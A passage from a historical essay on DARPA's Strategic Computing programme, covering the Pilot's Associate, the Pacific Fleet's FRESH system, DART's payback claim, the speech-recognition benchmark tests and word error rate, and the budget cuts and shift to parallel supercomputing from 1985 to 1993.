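McDonnell's engineers rebuilt the system in five months. They replaced the tiny rules with larger blocks of knowledge, let the parts run without waiting for each other, and stopped using ART's slowest features. In the February 1989 demonstration, the simulated aircraft flew at 200 feet and 450 knots towards a column of tanks. When a missile site appeared on its route, the system planned a way round it. A message then redirected the aircraft to another group of tanks, and the system chose a low route that used hills as cover. After the attack, it plotted an escape from a second missile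 site.

All this ran in real time, but Lizza and colleagues call the system a "functional skeleton". The part that was supposed to monitor the whole aircraft only checked the fuel. The engineers had calculated a map of the dangerous areas before the flight, which took several minutes, and more threats could have slowed the route planner badly. Lizza and colleagues claim only that the improvement since June was impressive. It came from better software and a smaller task, whereas Strategic Computing had promised gains from new parallel machines.

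After the 1988 demonstrations, DARPA told the teams to design for processors that an existing or planned aircraft might carry. McDonnell chose the Navy's F/A-18. The new requirement made the project more practical, but it meant largely giving up the idea that the Pilot's Associate would create demand for new kinds of computer.

Lockheed found that its expert systems sometimes contradicted each other because each had its own objective. A tactics program might recommend turning away from an enemy while the mission planner recommended keeping course, and both could be right under their own rules. Asking the pilot to choose was impractical during a fight, so Lockheed used a "plan and goal graph", which linked possible actions to the purposes they might serve. The system used the graph to infer what the pilot was trying to do and choose advice that fitted. Geddes and Hammer (1990) describe how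 this allowed the system to adapt to a pilot's style of flying without asking questions.

McDonnell also connected its programs through a network of tasks. If a new missile site made the current route unsafe, the program responsible for the route attempted a fix. If that failed, the network passed the problem up to a program that handled the whole mission. In separate experiments, the team built a prototype that gave an acceptable answer when time was short and the best answer it could find otherwise.

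These were useful ideas, but the Pilot's Associate never went into service. According to Good Science Project, its fate became clear around 1991. The system could not reliably recognise certain enemy manoeuvres or predict the aircraft's positions relative to each other. Banks and Lizza also wrote that the project still needed better methods for handling uncertainty, modelling the pilot and checking large rule-based programs. Lockheed's team did work on checking the programs. *Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) describes making testing part of the design process instead of leaving it to the end.

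Moving the software into an aircraft was another problem. McDonnell planned to rewrite it from LISP into C++ first and into Ada, the Defense Department's standard language, only later, because the Ada software for running programs across several processors was not mature enough. The 1990 workshop had warned that converting LISP to Ada might be harder than expected and produce inefficient programs. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) gives 1992 as the programme's last year and recommends its technology for the pilots of unmanned aircraft, who also make decisions under pressure. The Army later developed its own "associate" for helicopters, which *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* (Hannen, 1999) ranks among the largest projects of its kind in the world.

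### Planning for the Pacific Fleet

The Navy got a working system sooner. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor had to track the condition of its ships and decide which to send where. If a ship broke down, for instance, the staff might have to find a replacement that was close enough and had the right equipment. DARPA planned five expert systems for the headquarters. The first, FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System), monitored the fleet's readiness and helped to allocate ships. CASES (Capabilities Assessment Expert System) would compare American and enemy forces, and the other three would simulate campaigns, write operation plans and help with strategy.

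The developers worked in a room near the headquarters and used the same incoming data as the staff, but on computers isolated from real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. FRESH arrived in June 1986 after about two years of development, and DARPA and Navy leaders saw it working by the end of August. By 1987, according to Good Science Project, it could cut the time for planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, and the fleet had begun using it to monitor ships.

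That is a tenfold saving, but "as little as" suggests a best case, and a fair comparison would also cover the quality of the plans. The fleet's decision to use FRESH in daily work is stronger evidence that it was useful. The evidence for CASES is weaker. Hayes-Roth wrote that it let the fleet's commander simulate and compare campaign strategies, but his company had supplied the software for the prototype.

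Carnegie Mellon developed another battle management system for use aboard ship, which the Navy installed for testing in early 1986 and took on a six-month cruise later that year. It did not yet run in real time. Many of the university's researchers had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data, sent the Navy a new version twice a year and waited to hear how it had performed. The system grew out of ZOG, an earlier shipboard project. Allen Newell, who had worked on ZOG, told a colleague that it contained no AI.

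FRESH had an easier job than the Pilot's Associate. It used reports that the staff already received, whereas the Pilot's Associate had to work out what an enemy aircraft was doing from imperfect sensors. The staff could wait an hour for an answer and check it before acting. FRESH was also useful before the other four systems were ready, while a pilot needed all the advice to fit together. Its job was close to the routine staff work that Robert Everett had wanted DARPA to automate first.

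Working beside the users at Pearl Harbor must have helped too. But the Pilot's Associate teams also built quick prototypes and consulted experienced aircrew, so the development method cannot explain the whole difference. Other projects of the time fit the same pattern. Edward Gliatti, who evaluated the 1991 NATO symposium, found that the systems closest to use were in fault diagnosis and navigation. He attributed the progress of two American projects to their small size and limited complexity. At the 1990 workshop, a sceptical British Tornado pilot accepted the idea of an electronic crew member after he thought of one job for it, getting him home from a raid when he was low on fuel.

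### DART and the payback claim

People planning how to move an army can also wait for a program's answer. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–1991, American forces planned and scheduled transport with a program called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), which was not one of the applications in the 1983 plan. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. It took hours to produce plans that would have taken weeks with older methods.

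Russell and Norvig also repeat DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid the agency's 30-year investment in AI. A narrower version of the claim covers only the AI spending within Strategic Computing. Their textbook includes no calculation for the broader claim, and people tend to repeat the narrower version without a calculation too.

Roland and Shiman's budget figures give a rough idea of how much DART would have had to save. Strategic Computing raised DARPA's annual spending on AI from $14 million to $44 million. If the extra $30 million continued every year from 1984 to 1990, it came to $210 million. The 30-year total is $630 million without adjusting for inflation, assuming $14 million a year for the first 23 years and $44 million a year for the last seven. Both totals are probably too high, since DARPA spent much less on AI in the early 1960s and cut its budgets in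 1986. Even so, the 30-year claim could require about three times the saving of the smaller one.

The planners' time could not have been worth nearly that much. If DART had saved 100 planners a month's work each, at an assumed cost of $100,000 a year per planner, the saving would have been less than $1 million. Nearly all of the claimed saving would have had to come from using fewer ships and aircraft, or using them for less time. Measuring that would require comparing DART's schedule with the one that older methods would have produced for the same troops and cargo. The speed of planning is good evidence that DART was useful, but no calculation supports either version of the payback claim.

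## Speech and language research and its shared tests, 1984–1993

Speech and language research left better evidence of progress than DART did, because from 1987 DARPA's contractors tested their programs on the same recordings and reported the same kind of score. Roland and Shiman count both fields among the successes of Strategic Computing. They write that speech recognition beat the numerical goals of the 1983 plan, and that natural-language work beat its goals for error rate and vocabulary. They quote no error rates, and the plan had set no error-rate goals for speech. The test results support only part of their verdict.

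### How the shared tests began

The 1983 plan did not provide for shared tests of speech. DARPA's planners wanted common test programs for comparing new computers, but they meant to judge speech and language software by what the three military applications turned out to need.

At first, managers had to judge progress in other ways. J. Allen Sears, a naval officer who took over the speech programme in 1984, met his contractors about every six months to hear their reports. The researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of him, but according to Roland and Shiman, an attentive manager could still learn a lot by watching how well each talk held the other researchers' attention.

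A Strategic Computing draft of December 1985 set out the main issues in testing. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory (renamed NIST in 1988), discussed them during 1986 with researchers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Texas Instruments and two speech companies, BBN and Dragon Systems. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, describes the first round. The system that grew out of it had four parts:

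- Common recordings. BBN wrote sentences about managing a naval fleet, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The collection, which Price, Fisher and colleagues (1988), in *The DARPA 1000-word resource management database for continuous speech recognition*, describe, became known as Resource Management. It held more than 21,000 utterances by 160 speakers.
- Hidden test data. Developers could train their programs on about half of the recordings. The Bureau released small parts of the rest shortly before each meeting, starting with 100 sentences for each laboratory in the last week of February 1987.
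- One scoring rule. Each laboratory used its own scoring software in March 1987, and the Bureau supplied a standard program from October. It also had to settle details such as whether "San Diego" was one word or two.
- Regular meetings. There were five rounds of tests between March 1987 and October 1989, and the laboratories reported their results to one another.

Participants give much of the credit to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. In his 1969 article, John Pierce had accused speech researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit. The linguist Mark Liberman argues that Wayne could restart funding in 1986 because tests run by a neutral agency protected the programme against that charge. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, agree that no other kind of programme could have won funding in the United States at the time.

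This probably gives the tests too much credit for the first grants. DARPA returned to speech research in 1984 under a plan with no shared tests, and the draft on testing dates from before 1986. The tests better explain why the funding continued, since Wayne could show sponsors a falling error rate.

### Counting the errors

To score a sentence, the Bureau's program lined up the words the speaker had read with the words the recogniser produced, choosing the alignment with the lowest total penalty. It then counted substitutions ($S$), where the recogniser gave a wrong word, deletions ($D$), where it missed a word, and insertions ($I$), where it added one. If the speaker read $N$ words, then

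$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone reads "how many ships are in the gulf" and the recogniser returns "show how many chips are in gulf". It has inserted "show", substituted "chips" for "ships" and deleted "the". Three errors for seven spoken words give a word error rate of 43%, although the recogniser got five of the seven words (71%) right.

Because insertions count as errors, the error rate can exceed 100%. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA* tests (Pallett, 1988) gives typical figures for the best and worst results of October 1987. The best were about 2.5% substitutions, 2.5% insertions and 1.5% deletions, or 6.5% in total. The worst were 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions, or 154.5% in total, and came from programs running without a grammar to limit the possible sentences.

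The measure also understated the errors of bad recognisers. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa, simulated strings of errors whose true number he knew and scored them in the same way. The alignment found chance matches and merged separate errors into one. In a case similar to the worst October results, his figures imply a true error rate of 181%, which the scoring reduced to 154%. The difference was negligible for good recognisers, so the bias mattered less as the programs improved.

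### The 1,000-word task

Most of the successful recognisers were statistical. They treated speech as a sequence of basic sounds, about 48 in DARPA's list plus silence, and used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to produce a given signal. They also estimated which words tend to follow which. Given a signal $A$, the program looked for the word sequence $W$ with the highest value of

$$P(A \mid W) \times P(W)$$

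The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how likely people are to say them. "Right" and "write" fit the same sound equally well, but "turn right" is much more common than "turn write", so its second term is higher and the program picks it without needing a hand-written rule. More recordings gave better estimates, so the shared collection helped developers build their programs as well as test them.

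The 1976 comparison had failed partly because each developer chose its own task. From June 1988 every laboratory had to run the same sentences twice. In one run, any of the roughly 1,000 words could follow any other. In the other run, a "word-pair" grammar listed which words could follow each word, which reduced the average number of possible next words, called perplexity, to about 60.

The results below are from 1988. BYBLOS was BBN's recogniser, and Kai-Fu Lee developed SPHINX at Carnegie Mellon.

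| System | Speakers | Grammar | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYBLOS | Known, with 28 minutes of training speech from each | Tightest of three | 1.4% |
| SPHINX | New to the system | Perplexity 20 | 4% |
| SPHINX | New to the system | Word-pair, perplexity 60 | 6% |
| SPHINX | New to the system | None, perplexity about 1,000 | 29% |

Kubala, Chow and colleagues (1988) reported the lowest figure, for BYBLOS on the DARPA 1000-word task. But SPHINX was arguably the bigger advance because it worked for speakers it had not been trained on. The 1983 plan did not schedule that capability for a large-vocabulary system until 1992.

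Carnegie Mellon's SPHINX scores came from a small set of recordings that were no longer new. The university reported the scores in April 1988, using 150 sentences from the March and October 1987 tests. At a little over eight words a sentence, the sample contained about 1,250 words, so a difference of one percentage point was only about 12 words.

SPHINX's 6% word error rate might have felt worse to a user than it sounds. If the errors fell at random, the system would have got every word right in only about 60% of sentences. Many of the mistakes were harmless, though, since good recognisers often just missed the word "the". The 6% includes these mistakes, so it is not comparable with the 5% that Harpy scored in 1976, which counted only errors of meaning.

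### Air travel, newspapers and text

In June 1990 DARPA's contractors reported their first results on the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which volunteers asked about flights in their own words rather than reading out prepared sentences. The volunteers spoke to what seemed to be a working computer, while a hidden person did some of the interpreting. The task used data from the *Official Airline Guide*, and the recognisers' vocabularies were typically under 2,000 words.

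The air-travel tests measured speech recognition and language understanding separately, whereas a demonstration usually mixes them together. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) lists one test for recognising the words, another for understanding a correct written version of the question, and a third for going from speech to an answer. If a program did well on the second test and badly on the third, its developers knew that the recogniser was the problem. But the questions covered only air travel, so a program that understood them could not necessarily help an admiral plan a battle.

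The other new task was dictation from the *Wall Street Journal*. Vocabularies in the tests of November 1992 to January 1993 ranged from 5,000 to more than 20,000 words. With the larger vocabulary, even the best systems in the official tests of 1992 and 1993 got more than one word in ten wrong. This error rate was higher than SPHINX's because the task was harder, since newspapers use many more words and have no word-pair grammar.

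DARPA supported a series of Message Understanding Conferences on written text. The first, in 1987, had no formal scoring. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) says that the second used Navy operational messages in 1989 and the third used news reports in 1991. Programs had to read each text and fill in a form with details such as who had done what, where and to whom. The organisers compared the answers with forms that people had filled in.

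This kind of test needs two scores. Recall is the share of the correct details that a program finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct. If a text contains 20 details and a program gives 16 answers, 10 of them right, its recall is 50% and its precision 62.5%. A program can raise its precision by giving only the answers most likely to be correct, but this usually lowers its recall. The best programs of 1991 found only about half of the details.

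### Checking the 1983 objectives

The table compares the plan's speech and language objectives with the closest published evidence.

| Fiscal year | Objective | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Speech: 100 words, known speaker, severe noise, moderate stress | Lincoln Laboratory at MIT made no errors in 1,680 words of normal speech, with a 105-word vocabulary | Vocabulary met, noise not shown |
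| 1988 | Speech: sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, quiet | BYBLOS and SPHINX | Met, and exceeded by SPHINX |
| 1989 | Speech: 200 words, any speaker, severe noise, high stress | No shared test under these conditions | Not shown |
| 1992 | Speech: sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, natural grammar, moderate noise | Dictation tests with over 20,000 words | Vocabulary exceeded, noise not shown |
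| 1986 | Language: commands, data and queries | Products with similar abilities already on sale in 1983 | Probably met |
| 1988 | Language: paragraph-length intelligence reports | Navy messages in the 1989 conference | Attempted a year late |
| 1990 | Language: conversation while planning a task | Air-travel questions | Partly met at most |
| 1993 | Language: planning help for several users, drawing on streams of text | News reports in the 1991 conference | Not shown |

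Roland and Shiman's verdict fits large-vocabulary speech well. They report that 10,000-word systems were running by the end of the programme, and the dictation tests used much larger vocabularies. Those tests began in November 1992, weeks after the fiscal year ended, which is a small delay for a nine-year forecast. The missing error rate matters more, because a system that gets one word in ten wrong may be good enough for some uses and not for others.

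The program also had objectives for recognizing speech in a noisy cockpit, and Texas Instruments was responsible for combining the work on noisy speech for the Pilot's Associate. Success on the naval sentences in the Resource Management tests is not evidence that this work succeeded, because people read them into a noise-cancelling headset microphone. The visitors who tried the systems in person did so in a conference room or computer laboratory with nobody else talking.

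The claim that research exceeded the original goals is weaker still for language, and seems wrong for text. The 1986 objective was easy, since the planners expected the first system only to "slightly extend" existing methods. The plan also set a target of 95% accuracy for reading text. Accuracy is not quite the same measure as recall, but a program that misses half the details is far from that target. Natural-language research did make progress, and the conferences gave researchers a way to measure it.

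### Tests and demonstrations

The first rounds of speech testing included a kind of demonstration, in which three "live talkers" visited BBN and Carnegie Mellon in March 1987 to read 30 sentences each. Two of the talkers were supposed to wait for the computer to recognise each sentence before reading the next. The systems got through only three to five sentences in half an hour, so the visitors read out the rest for processing later. At that speed a user might have to wait six minutes or more for a reply, a delay that an error rate from recordings would not have shown.

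The live sessions also showed that the success of a demonstration can depend on who is speaking. Pallett reports that the visitors' error rates were similar to those of the recorded speakers but higher than those of some "highly experienced speakers" whom laboratories used for their own demonstrations. Practised speakers know how to talk to the machine, and an audience cannot tell how much this helps. The Denver team could similarly choose a road it knew well, though the audience would still see if the vehicle drove into a ditch.

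A staged run can still show whether the parts work together at a reasonable speed, but it gives little evidence of how often they fail, because it includes few cases, usually chosen by the organisers. A shared test covers hundreds of cases and lets a sponsor compare methods, but it can leave out the parts of the job that are hard to score. The Bureau dropped the live sessions in June 1988 because they took so much work. After that, laboratories only had to report their processing times.

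Developers can also game shared tests. BBN and Carnegie Mellon had the full list of sentences from which the Bureau drew its test material, so only the recordings were new, and Pallett noted that some grammars had been fitted to that list. The rules banned developers from tuning their systems on the test recordings but let them run the same recordings again to compare grammars, algorithms and other design choices. Pallett acknowledged that doing this extensively amounted to training on the test.

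The organisers gradually closed some of these gaps. Eight of the 12 speakers in the June 1988 test also appeared in material that developers might have used for training. At a meeting in May 1988, researchers agreed on a standard set of 72 training speakers that excluded those eight. The Bureau also held back a separate set of recordings for later rounds. These measures made cheating harder, but they relied on the laboratories reporting honestly, since each ran the tests on its own computers.

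### The objection to narrow tasks

Many researchers disliked the new system. Liberman recalls complaints that it was like being back in first grade, with someone telling them what to do and then testing them over and over. A laboratory that expects a test in six months has a reason to work on cutting its error rate by half a percentage point and to postpone a new idea that might worsen its scores for two years. The smallest gains may not be real. The 100 test sentences for new speakers in March 1987 contained 836 words, so half a percentage point was about four words.

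Church and Hestness favour testing, but they worry about "mindless metrics" and a research literature that has become a giant leaderboard, where a paper needs a better score but no explanation of why its method works. High scores may also fail to carry over to new kinds of use. Thirty years later, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google were still making this complaint in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021).

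Supporters of the tests reply that the tasks did not stay narrow. By 1991 Wayne was planning to replace Resource Management with a harder task, and within two years the largest vocabularies had grown twentyfold. Small gains also add up when everyone can see which method produced them. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to two tests a year later tested their own programs every hour.

The tests also attracted groups that DARPA did not fund. AT&T took part as a volunteer, and by late 1993 so did groups from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to the abstract of a talk at AAAS (2011), the American science association, the tests began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to exchange ideas. A newcomer with the recordings and the scoring program could find out within days how well a method worked, without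 building a vehicle or winning a defence contract.

This is a good answer, at least for speech, to the charge that shared tests hold back research. It does not help a sponsor choose the right task. In 1991 Wayne listed two collections for testing speech recognition, the naval sentences and the air-travel questions. A laboratory could lead on both without knowing whether its recogniser would work in a fighter aircraft.

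## Budget cuts, a new goal and the quiet end, 1985–1993

When Strategic Computing's budget came under pressure in 1986, most of the program had nothing comparable to the falling error rate that speech researchers could show their sponsors. Cooper, Conway and Kahn, who had made the program's promises, had all left DARPA in 1985. Over the next few years their successors gave up machine intelligence as the main goal and put more of the money into fast general-purpose computers, a change DARPA never formally explained to Congress.

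### What the programme asked for and what it got

The planners of 1983 expected spending to reach $150 million in 1986 and stay there. Roland and Shiman's figures show what happened instead.

| Fiscal year | 1983 plan ($ million) | Later request or hope ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 142 | 104, plus 12 that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University |
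| 1987 | about 150 | 124 | 102 |
| 1988 | about 150 | – | 132 |

Over these four years the programme received about three-quarters of what the planners had expected. Its funding peaked in 1988 and was back below $100 million by 1990.

The shortfall in 1985 was largely due to research that continued but was no longer counted as part of Strategic Computing. According to DARPA's *Justification of Estimates for Fiscal Year 1986* (1985), the Strategic Defense Initiative had taken over research on optical components and on gallium arsenide, a material for faster chips. DARPA also moved its work on optical signal processing into a basic research budget.

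Congress had already cut defence research when, in December 1985, Reagan signed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. Reagan exempted military personnel and missile defence, so the rest of the Defense Department had to take larger cuts. The two DARPA offices that ran most of the computing work took 62% of the agency's cuts. Their combined budget fell from $245 million in January 1986 to $169 million in July.

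DARPA's new leaders also had other interests. Robert Duncan, the next director, favoured the National Aerospace Plane, which was meant to fly to the edge of space. It cost $100 million in 1987, nearly as much as Strategic Computing. His deputy, James Tegnalia, preferred weapons to computers and took money from the computing budget for a programme on tank armour. Strategic Computing still made up 13% of DARPA's budget in 1987 and an estimated 15% in 1988, based on the agency totals of $780 million and an estimated $880 million in DARPA's *Amended FY 1988/1989 Biennial Budget Justification of Estimates* (1988).

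Some insiders blamed the cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more. That is plausible for computer architecture, whose budget fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986 and then to $21 million in 1987. It is less plausible for AI, whose budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986 and rose to $22.9 million in 1987. The cuts did hurt AI indirectly, because the land vehicle and battle management teams never got some of the parallel machines they were expecting. Faster machines might have helped with the vehicle's slow vision programs, but people would still have had to write the rules that other AI programs relied on.

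### Amarel puts the pieces together

Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, took over from Kahn at IPTO in September 1985 with a promise of $192 million for his office. He believed in the programme, including its military applications, but found that nobody was formally in charge of it. Cooper had deliberately spread it over five offices. One of them paid for the land vehicle in Denver and its vision and route-planning research, while IPTO paid for other vision research and its own vehicle, Navlab.

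In the spring of 1986 Amarel persuaded Duncan to merge these two offices into the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO), which then controlled about 75% of the programme's money. Clinton Kelly, the land vehicle's manager, became special assistant for Strategic Computing. The other office directors proposed projects but needed Kelly's signature to spend anything.

This was a sensible fix, made just as funding ran short. Amarel spent much of his two years defending computer research to Duncan and Tegnalia, and returned to Rutgers in the autumn of 1987. When he left, 153 projects were under way at 91 institutions.

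By then DARPA had also added four applications to the original three. One would help an Army corps write a battle plan in two hours instead of three days. Two would search radar images and reconnaissance photographs for military targets. The last, "smart weapons", would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had said the land vehicle would eventually be used for this. The planners of 1983 had reserved the right to change the applications, so DARPA did not have to withdraw a promise. The managers of the new projects had a better idea of what AI could deliver, but they were also competing with the original three for a shrinking budget.

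### Schwartz's surfers

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, succeeded Amarel and disagreed with the whole approach. He compared DARPA to a swimmer who struggles towards a chosen point on the horizon whatever the current, and wanted it to act like a surfer, who watches for a good wave and rides it. By a wave he meant a field that was already advancing quickly, where a small amount of money could have a large effect.

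He argued first that the budget was too small. An IBM official had told him that the company spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers. He thought an office with less than a fifth of that could not force progress in a field where progress was difficult, as it was in AI. In his view, computers were still too slow for AI, and its methods did not scale, so a program that solved a small problem often failed on a larger one. Fixing that would take new ideas, which nobody could produce on demand. He said that pursuing AI with the existing methods was like rowing to the moon, where adding rowers does not help.

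ISTO's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz cut funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990 and canceled the land vehicle project. But he gave more money to speech recognition and Navlab, and started new work on neural networks and machine learning.

The AI researchers thought Schwartz had made up his mind in advance. Before one visit, he asked Carnegie Mellon to show what it had achieved in three years. Allen Newell and Raj Reddy led a presentation with measurements of progress in speech, driving and language. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement at all, because he "didn't see any new ideas".

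The two sides were judging different things. Schwartz had reason to want more than rising scores, because a program can score better every year with more rules and a faster computer without getting closer to working on large problems. But his standard would have led him to undervalue speech recognition, which had improved mainly because researchers applied statistical methods from the 1970s to much larger collections of recordings. He increased its budget anyway, partly because the field used shared tests.

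In November 1987, two of DARPA's AI managers, Allen Sears and Robert Simpson, asked Reddy for help. Their superiors wanted to know what the field had accomplished, how to measure its progress, what breakthroughs to expect in the next ten years and what they would cost. George Heilmeier had asked similar questions twelve years earlier. Simpson compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems in use or at the prototype stage, and said he could fund a decade of AI research for the price of one bomber.

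This was good evidence that AI was cheap and sometimes useful. It did not answer Schwartz's main objection, since all eighty specialised systems could work without any of them scaling to a harder problem. But it convinced Craig Fields, DARPA's chief scientist and later its director, to restore much of the funding for basic AI research in 1991.

A better reply would have been that DARPA had helped to start the wave Schwartz thought was the best one available, parallel computing. The agency had funded two parallel machines, the Butterfly since 1977 and the Connection Machine since 1981, when hardly anyone was buying such computers. A sponsor that only surfs depends on someone else to fund a field at that stage, and once a wave is easy to see, companies such as IBM can see it too.

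### Squires and the parallel machines

Stephen Squires had run DARPA's architecture programme almost from the start. He came from the National Security Agency, which bought the fastest available computers to break codes, and he was convinced that conventional designs would soon reach their limits.

Squires developed his method by studying the ILLIAC IV, IPTO's earlier parallel computer. Its price had risen from $8 million to $31 million, not counting software, and it ran at about a twentieth of the planned speed. Kahn still considered it a success because it proved that a large parallel machine could work and introduced several technologies that the industry later adopted. Squires blamed its problems on the same new technologies. Because the processors, memory, storage and circuit boards were all new, a fault in any of them could disrupt the others and was hard to trace.

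He decided that each new machine should differ from the last as little as possible, preferably in only one way. He called this the "gray code" approach, after a way of numbering in which only one digit changes at each step. Intel's Touchstone project followed it closely. The first machine, in March 1989, added a way to move data in and out of an existing design. The next had a new processor, and the third, in 1991, had a new network connecting the processors.

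Squires also divided the development of a computer into four stages:

1. Researchers work out a new idea on paper.
2. They simulate it or build a small prototype to show that the principle works.
3. They build a full prototype, which shows whether the machine is useful and whether a company could manufacture it.
4. A company puts the finished machine into production.

He backed several designs at once with small sums, and gave more to those that kept working as they grew. The land vehicle's managers, by contrast, had committed to dates before they had such evidence. His approach also kept the cost of failure low, as long as DARPA was willing to drop the weaker designs.

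During the budget crisis, AI managers mostly cut all their projects equally, but Squires performed what he called a "ruthless triage" and ended several projects, including two machines at Columbia University. He cut the work on prototypes by less than 4% and everything else, mostly software, programming tools and ways to measure performance, by 86%. He also found another sponsor in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that critics had once suspected Strategic Computing of secretly serving. In return for his advice, it contributed $15 million in 1987 and $209 million in total by 1992.

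### The Connection Machine

The best-known of these computers started as a machine for AI. Danny Hillis, a researcher at MIT, wanted to store knowledge as a network of linked concepts and search all of it at once. He designed a computer with many tiny processors, each with its own small memory, and in 1983 he and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines to build it. The full machine had 65,536 processors. A separate, ordinary computer sent them one instruction at a time, and every processor carried it out on its own data.

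Smoothing a picture shows the advantage of the Connection Machine's 65,536 processors. A picture of 256 by 256 points has one point for each processor. To blur it slightly, a program replaces each point with the average of itself and its four neighbours, which takes four additions and a division. A single processor has to do this 65,536 times, for a total of 327,680 operations. The Connection Machine needed only five instructions because it processed every point at once.

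Each of the machine's 65,536 processors handled a number one binary digit at a time, so adding two 32-digit binary numbers took at least 32 steps. The machine was therefore about 2,048 times (65,536 ÷ 32) as fast as an ordinary processor that added them in one step of the same length, before counting the time spent passing values between neighbouring processors.

Smoothing an image and forecasting the weather each involve applying one set of calculations to every cell in a grid, so the machine could serve scientists as well as vision researchers. Squires had noticed this by 1987, and DARPA paid to adapt the design for scientific arithmetic. By 1988 the resulting CM-2 sustained 2–10 billion operations a second on large problems.

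Expert systems were harder to divide up. In the earlier example of a truck that will not start, each rule needs the conclusion of the one before it, so a thousand processors would be no faster than one. More generally, if a program can divide a share $p$ of its work among $N$ processors and has to do the rest in sequence, the most it can gain is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

A weather program that can divide 99.9% of its work among processors runs about 985 times as fast on 65,536 processors as on one. In rule-based programs, matching rules against facts took 70–90% of the work. If such a program can divide only the matching, it can run at most 3.3 to 10 times as fast, however many processors it has. The planners of 1983 had hoped for speedups of as much as 10,000 times on some problems, which would require a program to divide at least 99.99% of its work.

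A programmer may get around the limit by finding other work to share out, such as exploring several hypotheses at once. The early stages of vision also suited the machines well. But the formula helps explain why faster hardware did so little for the kind of AI the programme had mostly paid for. Schwartz had seen the difficulty by 1984, when he chaired a White House panel on computer design that reported it was hard to derive any particular supercomputer from the requirements of AI.

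### A trillion operations a second

In the autumn of 1987 Squires proposed a five-year programme to build a general-purpose computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. A million processors, each performing a million operations a second, could reach that speed, but he thought a thousand processors running at a billion each would be the least risky option. He planned to build several generations of machines, each ten times as fast as the last. By 1988 he was asking for more than $1.1 billion over seven years.

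The 1983 plan had already set the same target for signal processors, as a step towards machine intelligence. Now the speed itself was the goal, and Squires intended to use it mainly for science and engineering, such as designing aircraft and new materials. Roland and Shiman call the proposal Strategic Computing without the AI. They think Squires had become obsessed with speed and assumed people would find uses for it.

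That judgment is a little harsh. For a time Squires had required new machines to run real applications as well as test programs, and he had recruited a software specialist, William Scherlis, to work on programming them. A speed target was also easier to check than a goal of machine intelligence, and progress towards it was quick. In March 1991 Thinking Machines claimed a record of 5.2 billion operations a second, and two months later an Intel machine reached 8.6 billion, though this was still less than 1% of the trillion-operation target.

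### The second plan and the missing reports

In the spring of 1989 Squires, by then director of Strategic Computing, set out to write its fifth annual report but instead produced a plan for a second phase, to run from 1990 to 1995. The plan was in some ways better than the original. It explained how DARPA would choose projects and when it would stop them, and it required each group to produce something that another group or an outside customer wanted to use. It kept the 1983 pyramid diagram, but machine intelligence no longer had its own level because Squires had put it under "software".

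DARPA never released this plan or published another annual report. When Fields, by then the director, testified to Congress in March 1990, he did not mention Strategic Computing by name.

DARPA officials later told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they had dropped the reports because researchers were using them as a guide to what DARPA wanted to hear. The agency preferred original proposals, they said. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993) notes that the reports, issued from 1985 to 1988, had covered projects, budgets and results, and that potential bidders were confused about the programme's direction without them. Roland and Shiman think DARPA had decided that the safest way to protect the programme was not to discuss it.

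Both explanations could be true, but the official one is incomplete. DARPA could have published results and spending without hinting at what it wanted next, and concern about copycat proposals does not explain why the name disappeared from testimony. Fields had worried since 1988 that Congress was asking what the programme had produced.

The White House removed Craig Fields as DARPA director in April 1990 after he used agency money to support an American electronics company. The Bush administration saw this as the government picking winners. Barry Boehm, who had replaced Jacob Schwartz at the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO), restored some of the AI funding and chose smaller applications with clearer limits, including DART, the transport planner used in the Gulf crisis. In June 1991 DARPA split ISTO in two, giving software and AI to Boehm and computers to Stephen Squires,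 although the original programme had depended on developing them together.

### Grand challenges

Scientists had been asking for faster computers for years. In 1983, the year DARPA published its plan for machine intelligence, an interagency panel recommended government action to keep the American lead in supercomputers (FCCSET, 1983). Cooper was not interested, and that August he told a conference at Los Alamos that Strategic Computing would concentrate on AI and that conventional supercomputers were of little use outside the national laboratories.

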